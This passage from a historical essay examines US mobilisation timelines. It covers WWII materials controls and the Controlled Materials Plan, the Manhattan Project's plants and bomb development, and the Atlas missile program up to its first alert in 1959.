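Ties in priority ratings caused delays. According to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, a manufacturer with more top-rated orders for parts than it could fill had to take them in order of arrival. The Navy might then receive electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for parts it needed at once.

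The larger problem was that the services had ordered more than the country could make, which a better queue would not have solved. In January 1942 the War Production Board added up their programs for the year and got about $60 billion, against an estimated limit of $40 billion. Industry beat that limit by about 10 percent and still fell far short of the orders. Too many half-finished projects were competing for the same inputs. Inspectors found some shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. Over the summer and fall, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly for lack of materials.

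One popular remedy was to appoint a "czar" with sweeping powers over a single shortage. This could move the shortage elsewhere. The Rubber Director, for example, wanted authority over scarce materials and parts that both his new rubber plants and other war programs needed. Nelson let him allocate rubber but kept control of everything else.

In October 1942 the board's planners reported that the programs for 1943 came to $115 billion, which they considered impossible. The argument that followed, which HistoryNet calls the Feasibility Dispute, ended in a compromise. The military accepted goals closer to what industry could produce, and Nelson agreed to a new system for distributing metals, run jointly by soldiers and civilians. The Army's supply program for 1942, set at $62 billion in February, was down to $31 billion by mid-November, roughly what industry delivered.

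### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The new system was the Controlled Materials Plan, designed by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board that September. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Almost every weapon needed at least one of them, so a service that received less metal would have to cut its program and would then need fewer workers and less of everything else.

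An earlier scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, had been far more ambitious. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks to the board, which decided what each plant could buy. It became compulsory for some 10,000 large contractors in October 1942, but the board did not have enough staff to run it well. Under Eberstadt's plan the board decided only how much metal each major user would get, and left most of the details to others:

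1. Manufacturers listed how much of each metal one unit of their product required. Subcontractors sent these lists to prime contractors, who added their own needs and sent the totals to the "claimant agency" they worked for, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission.
2. Each claimant agency estimated its requirements for the coming quarter and submitted them to the War Production Board.
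3. The board's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment, usually smaller than it had asked for.
4. The agency adjusted its programs to fit and divided the allotment among its prime contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket and identified the program and the month.
5. Prime contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest, with the number, to their subcontractors, who did the same.
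6. The firm that finally ordered the metal gave the number to the mill. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the board.

Cheating was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Firms that made common parts for many customers applied to the board directly, because tracing each part to a particular weapon would have been too complicated.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The committee allotted about 16.7 million, or 85 percent of the requests. This was still more than the expected supply, possibly because the committee wanted to keep the mills under pressure. The agencies then passed 15.9 million tons on to their prime contractors.

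Allotments had an advantage over priorities because they were fixed quantities. An official could stamp A-1 on a hundred contracts without running out of ratings, but an agency that gave a ton of steel to one contractor had one ton less for the others. Agencies still had a reason to exaggerate their requests to the board, and they continued to do so.

Eberstadt's team announced the plan on November 2, 1942, but finding and training experienced staff took months. Nelson fired Eberstadt in February 1943, before any of the plan took effect. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) reported that the plan came partly into operation on April 1 and fully on July 1, with fourteen claimant agencies by that summer.

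Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the plan as a retreat from detailed control, because it covered fewer materials than its predecessor and left more decisions to the services and contractors. That is true of raw materials, but the board was tightening its control of components such as valves, motors and bearings. Under an order of February 1943 it could approve and freeze delivery schedules, and for the scarcest parts it could choose which factory received an order. It later tried to trace some components to the specific ships or tanks that needed them, but it gave up much of this in February 1944 because of the paperwork.

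### What the annual totals hid

Most of the plan's reputation comes from the journalist Eliot Janeway's 1951 history of the mobilization. Janeway pointed out that munitions output was a little over $30 billion in 1942, without the plan, and almost $60 billion in 1943, with it. He wrote that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". R. Elberton Smith compared the plan's launch to D-Day in his official Army history, and textbooks repeated the story. Rockoff had accepted it too, in a 1984 book.

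Janeway's figures were about right, but yearly totals can't support his conclusion. Suppose a factory makes one gun in its first month, two in its second, and one more each month after that. It makes 78 guns in the first year and 222 in the second. If a new manager arrives in month 19, someone comparing the annual totals could credit the manager with nearly tripling output, although monthly output rose at the same rate throughout. Even if output had stopped growing when the manager arrived and stayed at 18 guns a month, the second year's total would still be 201.

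Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly figures put output at 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Even if the plan had caused all the growth after that, it would have raised output by only about a sixth. Kuznets's quarterly estimates suggest an even smaller possible effect, since war output rose just 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

They also searched for changes in trend between January 1942 and December 1943 and found none in total output. Among the individual categories, only ammunition production sped up, in February 1943, before the plan was in force. Production of guns and miscellaneous supplies slowed.

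Manufacturers might have changed their behavior as soon as they heard about the plan, which would make July 1943 the wrong date to test. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that they did. The board had already announced so many reforms that Business Week put the word "final" in quotation marks when it reported this one. Manufacturers who heard that steel would be rationed in eight months also had a good reason to hoard it.

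They then estimated the plan's effect directly, with a regression covering the months from January 1942 until output peaked:

Monthly growth in output (%) = *a* + *b* × ln(unemployed workers the month before) + *c* × plan

Here "plan" equals 1 once the plan was in operation and 0 before, so *c* measures the extra growth associated with it. The estimate of *c* was 1.16 percentage points a month, with a t-statistic of 0.41, below the value of about 2 that economists usually look for before they rule out chance. The unemployment term had a t-statistic of 3.45.

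The regression is weak evidence that the plan failed to speed up production. Its t-statistic implies a margin of error from roughly minus 4.5 to plus 6.8 percentage points a month, which includes some very large effects. There were too few months between the plan's introduction and the peak in output for a precise estimate. The timing is much stronger evidence, because it limits how much growth the plan could have caused, however well it worked.

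Metal production figures also suggest that the worst of the shortage was over before the plan could relieve it. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel in March 1944, and all three then fell because customers were ordering less. In the third quarter of 1943, the claimant agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel they had received. If steel had still been desperately short, contractors would have wanted all of it.

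New mills and smelters helped ease the shortage, and so, probably, did the cuts of November 1942, when the military gave up some of its impossible goals. Those cuts were an act of central control, and they came early enough to make a difference. Total output did not speed up afterwards, but without the cuts it might have slowed as more production lines ran out of parts. The monthly data show steady growth but can't identify its cause.

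Aircraft are the most doubtful case, since output per worker kept rising for several quarters after July 1943. But the office that distributed certain aluminum parts to aircraft makers overstated its needs at first, and it did not cut production plans when it received less, though the rules required it to. Its figures became realistic only after two quarters, about two months before aircraft output peaked. Aircraft makers therefore achieved most of their gains before anyone properly enforced the plan.

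### A gold rush with one big customer

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the mobilization was more like the California gold rush of 1849 than central planning. The government offered attractive prices for munitions and for the factories to make them, and companies and workers hurried to take advantage. After-tax corporate profits, in 1939 prices, rose from $6.0 billion in 1941 to $9.0 billion in 1942. When DuPont began a powder plant in southern Indiana, the nearby town grew from 800 people to 15,000. Henry Kaiser went into ships, steel, magnesium and aircraft, all of which were new to him.

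On this account, the weapons came later than the money because building takes time, and output could rise without Washington first finding the right system of control.

Comparing wartime firms to prospectors explains why so many firms and workers moved, but it understates what the government did. Prospectors decided where to dig, whereas in 1942 federal officials chose the product, often paid for the factory and picked the company to run it, and then bought everything it made. Even private investment depended on their decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (2013) notes that a 1940 law let firms deduct the cost of defense plants over five years instead of 16. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought such concessions were unavoidable. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) quotes his view that in a capitalist country "you've got to let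 business make money".

Government finance was therefore a way of directing production, though it worked through contracts more than commands. Landon-Lane and Rockoff accept that federal money created and sustained the boom, but they dispute that officials also had to decide who received each ton of steel.

### Stopping car production

The halt to civilian car production is probably the best example of an order that did what money alone could not have done. Carmakers used about 80 percent of the country's rubber, half its malleable iron and 13 percent of its copper. Knudsen had persuaded the big firms to convert a fifth of their facilities to defense, but through 1941 they still preferred to make cars. A firm that converted completely on its own would have lost its customers to competitors, but a ban removed that risk because it applied to every firm at once.

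The government took half a year to halt car production. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who was responsible for prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in future production. The Office of Production Management, which was full of industrialists, objected that the decision belonged to it. Roosevelt settled the dispute in August by giving that office the power over civilian supply. The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board then ordered a partial cut, which took effect at the end of November. The government stopped production completely only after Pearl Harbor. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the order to Henderson, while Gropman credits it to Nelson. The last car left the line on February 10, 1942.

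The auto industry went on to make about a fifth of all US munitions, including more than half of the aircraft engines and 80 percent of the tanks and tank parts. Higher prices would presumably have drawn some of the same plants into war work, so the ban on civilian car production was not responsible for all of this output, but it may well have saved months. The ban can't explain the jump in munitions output in January 1942, because carmakers were still making cars then and had yet to retool. Its benefits must have come later, as the converted plants started up.

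Some historians think that stronger control would have helped more. Paul Koistinen argues that divided authority and the influence of business and the military made the mobilization inefficient. Robert Cuff replies that Roosevelt had little choice, given how much power private companies had. Gropman rejects talk of a production miracle and thinks the country could have made more munitions sooner. These historians compare the real agencies with better ones, while Landon-Lane and Rockoff ask what one plan achieved. It is quite possible that good central control in 1940 would have sped up production and that the 1943 plan did not.

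### Matching causes to dates

Estimates of mobilization time should compare monthly output with the date a policy began to affect factories. The Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory eight months after it was announced, and output rose a great deal in those months. Annual figures make the plan appear responsible for all of the increase in 1943.

Monthly data can also make the War Production Board look more responsible for the rise in output than it was. Roosevelt created the board, headed by Nelson, on January 16, 1942, the month output began to rise faster. But it took over most of its people and methods from its predecessors, and the priority system got worse that spring. War production already took about 15 percent of industrial output when the Japanese attacked, according to *Defensive War*, and plants from the 1940 program were just opening.

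A follower that sets up a powerful agency should therefore not expect the agency itself to shorten construction by much. Command authority probably saves the most time when suitable plants exist but their owners are using them for something more profitable, as the carmakers were in 1941. When the plants have not been built, timing depends most on when someone orders and pays for them.

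## The Manhattan Project from decision to usable bombs

When the Manhattan Project took shape in 1942, no country had an industry for making bomb material, and scientists had tried the necessary processes only in laboratories. An atomic bomb depends on fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron (an uncharged particle found in nuclei) hits certain kinds of uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If this chain reaction grows fast enough, the uranium explodes.

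### Choosing a starting date

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered fission just before Christmas 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to warn President Roosevelt that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed to be working on it. Roosevelt set up a committee that October. It first spent money in February 1940, a sum of $6,000, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the Energy Department's official history.

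Progress was slow for the next year and a half. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences thought a bomb was possible, but certainly not before 1945. British scientists on the MAUD Committee were more definite. In July 1941 they calculated that about ten kilograms of one form of uranium would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime science office, briefed the president on these findings on October 9. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible, but to come back for permission before starting production.

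The Army took over construction in June 1942. On September 17 it put the whole project under Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, and scientists exploded the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945.

| Clock starts at | What existed by then | Time to first test (July 1945) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | A laboratory result | 6 years 7 months |
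| Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Small university experiments | 5 years 11 months |
| Roosevelt backs an all-out research effort, October 1941 | A British estimate of the bomb's size | 3 years 9 months |
| Groves takes command, September 1942 | Four possible production processes | 2 years 10 months |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants, December 1942 | A working chain reaction and a site in Tennessee | 2 years 7 months |

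July 1941, four years before the test, is a better date for the alarm than that of Einstein's letter. The letter, though the most famous alarm, persuaded Roosevelt to fund only a little research. He and his advisers saw no need for a large effort until they had the British findings.

The go-ahead date is harder to choose. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project and that its essential pieces were in place by January 1942, when Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK". But Roosevelt did not commit the money for production plants until December 1942, which makes that month the best go-ahead date. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* also warns that applying the project's name to the earliest fission research hides how sharply the work changed direction in late 1942.

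Energy secretary Chris Wright's figure of two and a half years fits a start in early 1943. Gosling uses the same span, ending with the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. This count leaves out the years scientists spent finding out whether a bomb was possible.

All these figures stop at first output. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists only four devices: one for the test, two dropped on Japan and one unused. Groves had proposed more plant capacity for February 1946, but the war ended first. According to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the plants declined after the war, which left the American program languishing until the late 1940s. The wartime project therefore has no date for output at scale.

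### Why uranium and plutonium needed separate industries

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are chemically identical, so a factory has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1 percent. This separation produces enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium.

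The other material, plutonium, barely exists in nature. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered it in early 1941, and by May Seaborg had shown that it fissions more readily than uranium-235. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can dissolve the used uranium and extract the plutonium. But the used uranium is so radioactive that operators had to work by remote control from behind thick concrete. Engineers also had to scale up Seaborg's laboratory process about a billionfold.

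Whether a reactor works depends on a number called *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another fission:

Fissions in generation *n* = fissions in the first generation × *k*^(*n*−1)

If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows until the operators hold it steady. Cooling pipes and other equipment absorb neutrons and lower *k*, so the physicists needed a design with a *k* high enough to offset those losses.

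Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942, using 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide. The reaction produced half a watt. The day before, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building production plants.

Uranium enrichment and plutonium production had little in common. Enrichment required huge magnets or miles of gas-tight piping, while plutonium production required reactors, a river to cool them, and remote-controlled chemical plants.

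### Building the plants

Groves had the uranium plants built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, along with a pilot plant for plutonium. He had the full-scale plutonium plants built at Hanford, a thinly populated area on the Columbia River in Washington State.

| Plant | Process | Construction began | First ran | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | February 1943 | Autumn 1943 | Partly enriched samples, February 1944; weapon-grade uranium by early 1945 |
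| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | June 1943 | March 1945 | Feed for Y-12, spring 1945 |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion | After Groves's order of June 1944 | By March 1945 | Feed for Y-12, spring 1945 |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | Pilot reactor and chemical plant | February 1943 | November 1943 | Plutonium samples, spring 1944 |
| B reactor, Hanford | Full-scale plutonium production | August 1943 | September 1944 | First delivery, February 1945; larger amounts from May |

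Y-12 used magnets to bend a stream of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curved more sharply, so workers could collect them separately. A single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who developed the method for the project, arranged large vacuum tanks in ovals called racetracks, 96 to a track, between giant magnets.

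In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding the first racetrack by July 1. It started up that autumn, but tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut it down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second track had produced about 200 grams of 12 percent uranium-235 by the end of February 1944. The first four tracks did not run together until April, four months late.

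K-25 pumped uranium hexafluoride, a gas, through a metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Molecules carrying uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster. The standard physics of gases gives the most that one pass can achieve:

Gain in the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 = √(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043

Here 352 and 349 are the weights of the two molecules. Since each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.0043 at best, turning natural uranium into a half-and-half mixture takes about 1,150 perfect passes, and about 500 more would bring it to 90 percent uranium-235. The plant therefore had to be enormous. Its U-shaped building measured half a mile by 1,000 feet, and according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*, 12,000 people worked there.

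Workers began building K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier. In the late summer of 1943 planners dropped the troublesome upper stages and lowered the plant's target to about 50 percent enrichment, leaving Y-12 to do the rest. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

Philip Abelson had been enriching uranium for the Navy by heating one side of a thin layer of liquid and cooling the other. Bush's advisers had passed over this method more than once as too slow. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using it to give Y-12 a better starting material. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. The plant could use steam from K-25's power plant, which was nearly finished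 and not yet needed for K-25.

DuPont and the Chicago physicists had to choose a reactor design for Hanford while the science was still changing. They first favored helium cooling, then switched to water in February 1943 after Fermi's measurements gave a higher neutron multiplication factor (*k*) than expected. The final design had 200 tons of uranium and 1,200 tons of graphite, and needed 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute.

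Operators started the first Hanford reactor on September 27, 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, and by the next evening it had stopped. The reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them. DuPont's engineers had put in many more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary, despite complaints about excessive caution. Filling the extra tubes with uranium gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on February 2, 1945.

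That was 17 months after groundbreaking, about as long as Ford took to produce its first bomber at Willow Run, according to the slowest accounts. Hanford was fast partly because the project hardly waited for pilot plants. The X-10 pilot reactor started up more than two months after work had begun at Hanford, and in November 1942 the committee overseeing Groves had decided to take all three main processes straight to full scale. At Y-12, this decision led to months of breakdowns.

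### Several routes at once

In May 1942 Bush's advisers had four processes to choose from: gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation and the plutonium-producing reactor. They could not tell which would work first, so they recommended all four. Two separate materials also gave the project two chances, as the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* explains. If *n* independent methods each have a probability *p* of succeeding in time, then:

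Probability that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Three independent methods, each with even odds, would give an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success. The real methods were linked, because the plants competed for skilled workers and scarce equipment, and one bad physics estimate could hurt them all. This calculation also leaves out the possibility of combining partial successes, which turned out to matter a lot. By early 1945 Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, was running the Oak Ridge plants as a chain, with S-50 and K-25 supplying slightly enriched uranium for Y-12 to finish.

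Experts did a poor job of predicting which method would succeed. The centrifuge received much of the early funding, but Groves dropped it in November 1942 after parts kept failing in trials. The MAUD Committee had recommended gaseous diffusion alone and dismissed the electromagnetic method, thermal diffusion and plutonium. If Bush had followed that advice, the project would have depended entirely on a plant that began production in March 1945 and still needed Y-12 to finish the enrichment.

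Much of the project's spending looks unnecessary in hindsight. Brookings puts Oak Ridge at $1.19 billion through 1945, including $512 million for K-25 and $478 million for Y-12. Wellerstein estimates that Oak Ridge and Hanford together took about 80 percent of a $2 billion total, which leaves roughly $400 million for Hanford. According to ASCE's *Hanford B Reactor*, the first nine months of operation of Hanford's B reactor supplied the plutonium for both the July test and the Nagasaki bomb. A project that had built only the pilot reactor and Hanford might have tested a bomb on the same day for less than half the money. At Oak Ridge, S-50 closed in September 1945, about six months after it was finished, and Y-12 began shutting down the same month.

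Nobody could have known this in advance, though, and in the summer of 1944 plutonium looked like the worse bet.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

Below a certain amount of material, called the critical mass, too many neutrons escape for the chain reaction to grow. The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. A bomb has to bring its material together very quickly, because if a stray neutron sets off the reaction while the pieces are still approaching, they will melt before joining and the bomb will fizzle.

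Los Alamos planned gun-type bombs for both uranium and plutonium. But Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would absorb extra neutrons and partly turn into plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons by itself. In 1944, measurements on material from the X-10 reactor confirmed that the plutonium contained too much of it. No practical gun could fire fast enough to keep these neutrons from starting the chain reaction too early, and on July 17 the project canceled the plutonium gun. Hanford was then about two months from starting up, and no proven bomb design could use the plutonium it would make.

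The alternative was implosion. Explosives placed around a ball of plutonium would squeeze it from all sides at once until it became dense enough to explode. Implosion avoided the problem because it brought the material together much faster, but the shock wave had to be almost perfectly symmetrical. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea at Los Alamos with little support. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that much faster compression would be more even and require less plutonium. Oppenheimer had therefore already put more people on implosion by the time the gun failed.

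He reorganized the laboratory that same month. One new division designed the implosion bomb and another developed its explosives. The project approved a design in March 1945 and tested it one day short of a year after canceling the gun.

Parallel work helped here in three ways. Neddermeyer's small effort gave the laboratory a head start on implosion. The pilot reactor revealed the problem more than six months before Hanford delivered any plutonium, so it probably saved a similar amount of time. The uranium gun still worked, so the project had a reasonable prospect of one bomb even if implosion failed. In August 1944 Groves promised the Army's chief of staff a uranium bomb by August 1, 1945, with one or two more by the end of the year. The uranium bomb was ready almost exactly on time, but the implosion bombs he had hoped for in the second quarter of 1945 were late.

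### Money and people

Funding grew rapidly from $6,000 in 1940. Lawrence's research received $400,000 in December 1941. In mid-1942 officials proposed about $84 million for the following year, and that December Roosevelt approved $500 million. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the total cost at $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, compared with an early estimate of about $148 million through 1944. In the peak year, the project took about 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending. The paper dates that peak to 1946, but 1944 or early 1945 seems more likely given the monthly figure for mid-1944 and the closures of September 1945.

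According to Wellerstein (2013) in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the bomb cost a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. Money was therefore rarely the constraint after 1942. Brookings calculates an average cost of $5 billion per device in 1996 dollars, but this figure is high mostly because the plants had so far made few bombs, and almost all the money had gone on producing the first one.

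Employment peaked at around 125,000 in June 1944, or nearly one American in a thousand, more than a year before the test. Most of these workers built or ran plants. Planners had expected Oak Ridge to house about 13,000 people, but by September 1945 it had 75,000. Hanford's population reached 50,000 in the summer of 1944. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4 percent of the project's cost.

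### What the project borrowed

The plants were new, but the people who designed and ran them mostly came from existing organizations. DuPont already made explosives for the war and expected to move staff from that work. It was reluctant to join, and warned Groves that it could not mass-produce plutonium before 1945 even under the best conditions, and was unlikely to manage it at all. When it did join, it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, built Y-12, and Tennessee Eastman ran it. Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers made equipment.

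Some of the supplies the project needed already existed and required little more than paperwork and transport. Copper was scarce, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make magnet windings and electrical conductors for Y-12. About 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore were in storage on Staten Island, far more than the 150 tons that planners expected to need through mid-1944. Hanford took power from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams, but Oak Ridge had to add to its power supply. K-25's power station was the largest steam-electric plant in the world.

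Lawrence converted his 37-inch cyclotron, a particle accelerator, into a device for separating uranium. The conversion was fairly easy because both devices needed a vacuum chamber and a large magnet. The converted machine produced enriched samples for the project in early 1942, long before any plant could have.

The project also drew on outside scientific knowledge, much of it from people who had fled Europe. Szilard, Fermi, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner were already in the United States. Two other refugees, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, worked in Britain on the theory underlying the MAUD Committee's estimate. British researchers also led the early work on gaseous diffusion, and Britain later sent scientists to the American sites because it could not afford a full program of its own during the war.

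By December 1942 the United States already had the firms, uranium ore and physicists the project relied on, so a timeline measured from then leaves out the time needed to acquire them. A country with the same budget but without them would probably take longer.

### Groves's authority

Groves's predecessor, James Marshall, had delayed buying the Tennessee site so he could study it further, and had struggled to get a high enough priority for scarce materials. Groves settled both matters within two days of his appointment. High priority ratings were losing their value, but Groves had other advantages that Donald Nelson of the War Production Board lacked.

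Groves had one product to deliver and controlled the contracts, the sites and the laboratories. He answered to a committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office, which answered to a small group with direct access to the president. Secrecy kept other people from interfering. The early money came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check".

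The same secrecy hid a fivefold cost overrun, as Wellerstein points out, and kept the decision to use the bomb among very few people. It did not keep out Soviet spies.

Groves's authority saved time when work was waiting only on a decision. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design, telling them that wrong decisions were better than none. They agreed on a plan, although DuPont adopted a different design four months later. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with setting up Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. That would have been difficult without one person who could buy land, hire contractors and settle disputes.

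Groves's orders had less effect on technical problems. The first racetrack missed his July 1943 deadline by months, and a crash program did not quickly produce a good barrier for K-25. A priority rating also could not supply electronic tubes and generators that manufacturers had not made, and Y-12 was short of both throughout its construction.

### Waiting for the material

The slowest step was producing enough uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos froze the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945 and was confident enough to skip a test. But the bomb was not ready until around the start of August because Oak Ridge needed that long to enrich enough uranium.

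The plutonium bomb's explosives and its plutonium were ready at nearly the same time. Hanford began sending larger amounts of plutonium in May, while Los Alamos was still perfecting the implosion system. The laboratory had scheduled the test for July 4 and held it on July 16. Faster reactors alone would probably have brought the test forward by only a few weeks.

Estimates of the material a bomb needed also kept changing. In the autumn of 1942 Oppenheimer's group doubled the estimate from six months earlier, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb might need three times as much as previously thought. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12, although he suspected the estimates would come down again.

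Much of the delay at Hanford would have been hard to shorten by spending more money. Crews started on the B reactor itself in February 1944. They took until mid-May to finish the base and shield, another month to stack the graphite and install the top shield, and two more months to add the wiring and pipes. After the start-up in September, the uranium stayed in the reactor until Christmas Day, then had to be stored for several weeks while the worst of its radioactivity died away before chemists could extract the plutonium. Someone with a complete bomb design in 1943 would still have had to go through all these steps.

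## US missile and space programs before and after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Within five years the United States had satellites of its own, nuclear missiles on alert on land and at sea, and a program to reach the Moon. When Sputnik launched, the Air Force had already been running its first long-range missile as a crash program for more than three years, and the Navy had started its submarine missile ten months earlier. Many people nonetheless remember the whole effort as the American response to Sputnik.

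A ballistic missile fires its engines for a few minutes, coasts through space in a high arc and falls on its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can travel more than 5,000 miles, far enough to reach the Soviet Union from American soil. Intermediate-range missiles flew about 1,500 miles, so they needed bases in Europe.

### Why the Air Force waited until 1954

The aircraft company Convair began designing a long-range ballistic missile in 1946. The Air Force canceled the project a year later to save money, but Convair kept its engineers working on it with leftover funds and some of its own money. In January 1951 the Air Force gave Convair a new contract, for the missile that became Atlas. It still preferred winged missiles, which flew like aircraft without pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009), the Air Force spent more than $450 million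 on two of these, Snark and Navaho, over four years, compared with $26.2 million on the intercontinental ballistic missile. Under a compromise that Air Force officials reached in 1953, Atlas would have entered service in 1965.

Historians disagree about the reason for the delay. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study* emphasizes Air Force culture, in which officers won promotion by flying and commanding aircraft. In *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, Gainor (2011) argues that the weakness of early atomic bombs and the difficulty of building long-range rockets mattered more than culture.

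The technical requirements support Gainor. In 1951 the Air Force wanted a missile that could deliver an 8,000-pound warhead to within 1,500 feet of a target about 5,750 miles away. Convair thought this might take a rocket 160 feet long with five or six engines. In the late 1940s, a warhead fired about that far might have missed by 75 miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005).

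The hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in November 1952, made the whole problem easier. Scientists soon predicted that a warhead with the power of a million tons of TNT (one megaton) could weigh as little as 1,500 pounds, so a much smaller rocket could carry it. A bigger explosion also makes up for poor aim, because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power:

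Damage radius ∝ (explosive power)^(1/3)

A one-megaton warhead is 50 times as powerful as a 20-kiloton bomb of 1945, so its damage radius is about 3.7 times as large. If the older bomb was effective out to half a mile, the new one would reach nearly two. The Air Force relaxed its accuracy requirement for the Atlas missile to between two and three miles and chose a 75-foot design with three engines. Pilots' attitudes may explain why Atlas received so little money even for research, but an earlier crash program would have had to build a far larger and more accurate missile.

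### Atlas from go-ahead to first alert

The Atlas crash program grew out of alarm over Soviet weapons four years before Sputnik. In August 1953 the Soviet Union announced it had tested a hydrogen device, and intelligence reports suggested the Soviets were ahead in long-range missiles. Trevor Gardner, who advised the Air Force secretary on research, asked the mathematician John von Neumann to lead a committee on the question. The committee reported in February 1954 that the United States could have its first working ICBMs in five to six years if the Air Force relaxed its requirements and gave the program enough money and priority.

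In May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority. Neufeld (1990), the official Air Force history, dates this to May 14, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) gives May 28. President Eisenhower made Atlas a top national priority only in September 1955, but May 1954 is the better go-ahead date because that is when the Air Force ordered the fastest possible pace and a special organization to manage the work. ICBM research and development funding rose from $161 million to $1.3 billion between 1955 and 1957, according to Hallsell's *The ICBM turns 60*.

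Convair started building missiles in February 1955 and delivered the first in August 1956. The Air Force launched one on June 11, 1957, almost four months before Sputnik, and destroyed it when the engines lost thrust. The third attempt succeeded on December 17. On October 31, 1959, three armed missiles went on alert at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, five years and five months after the go-ahead.

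This was about as fast as the committee had predicted, based on the forecast of five to six years in Air & Space Forces Magazine's chronology. A later article in the magazine gives the forecast as six to eight years from the start of design, which makes the program look well ahead of schedule.

### What Sputnik changed in the Atlas schedule

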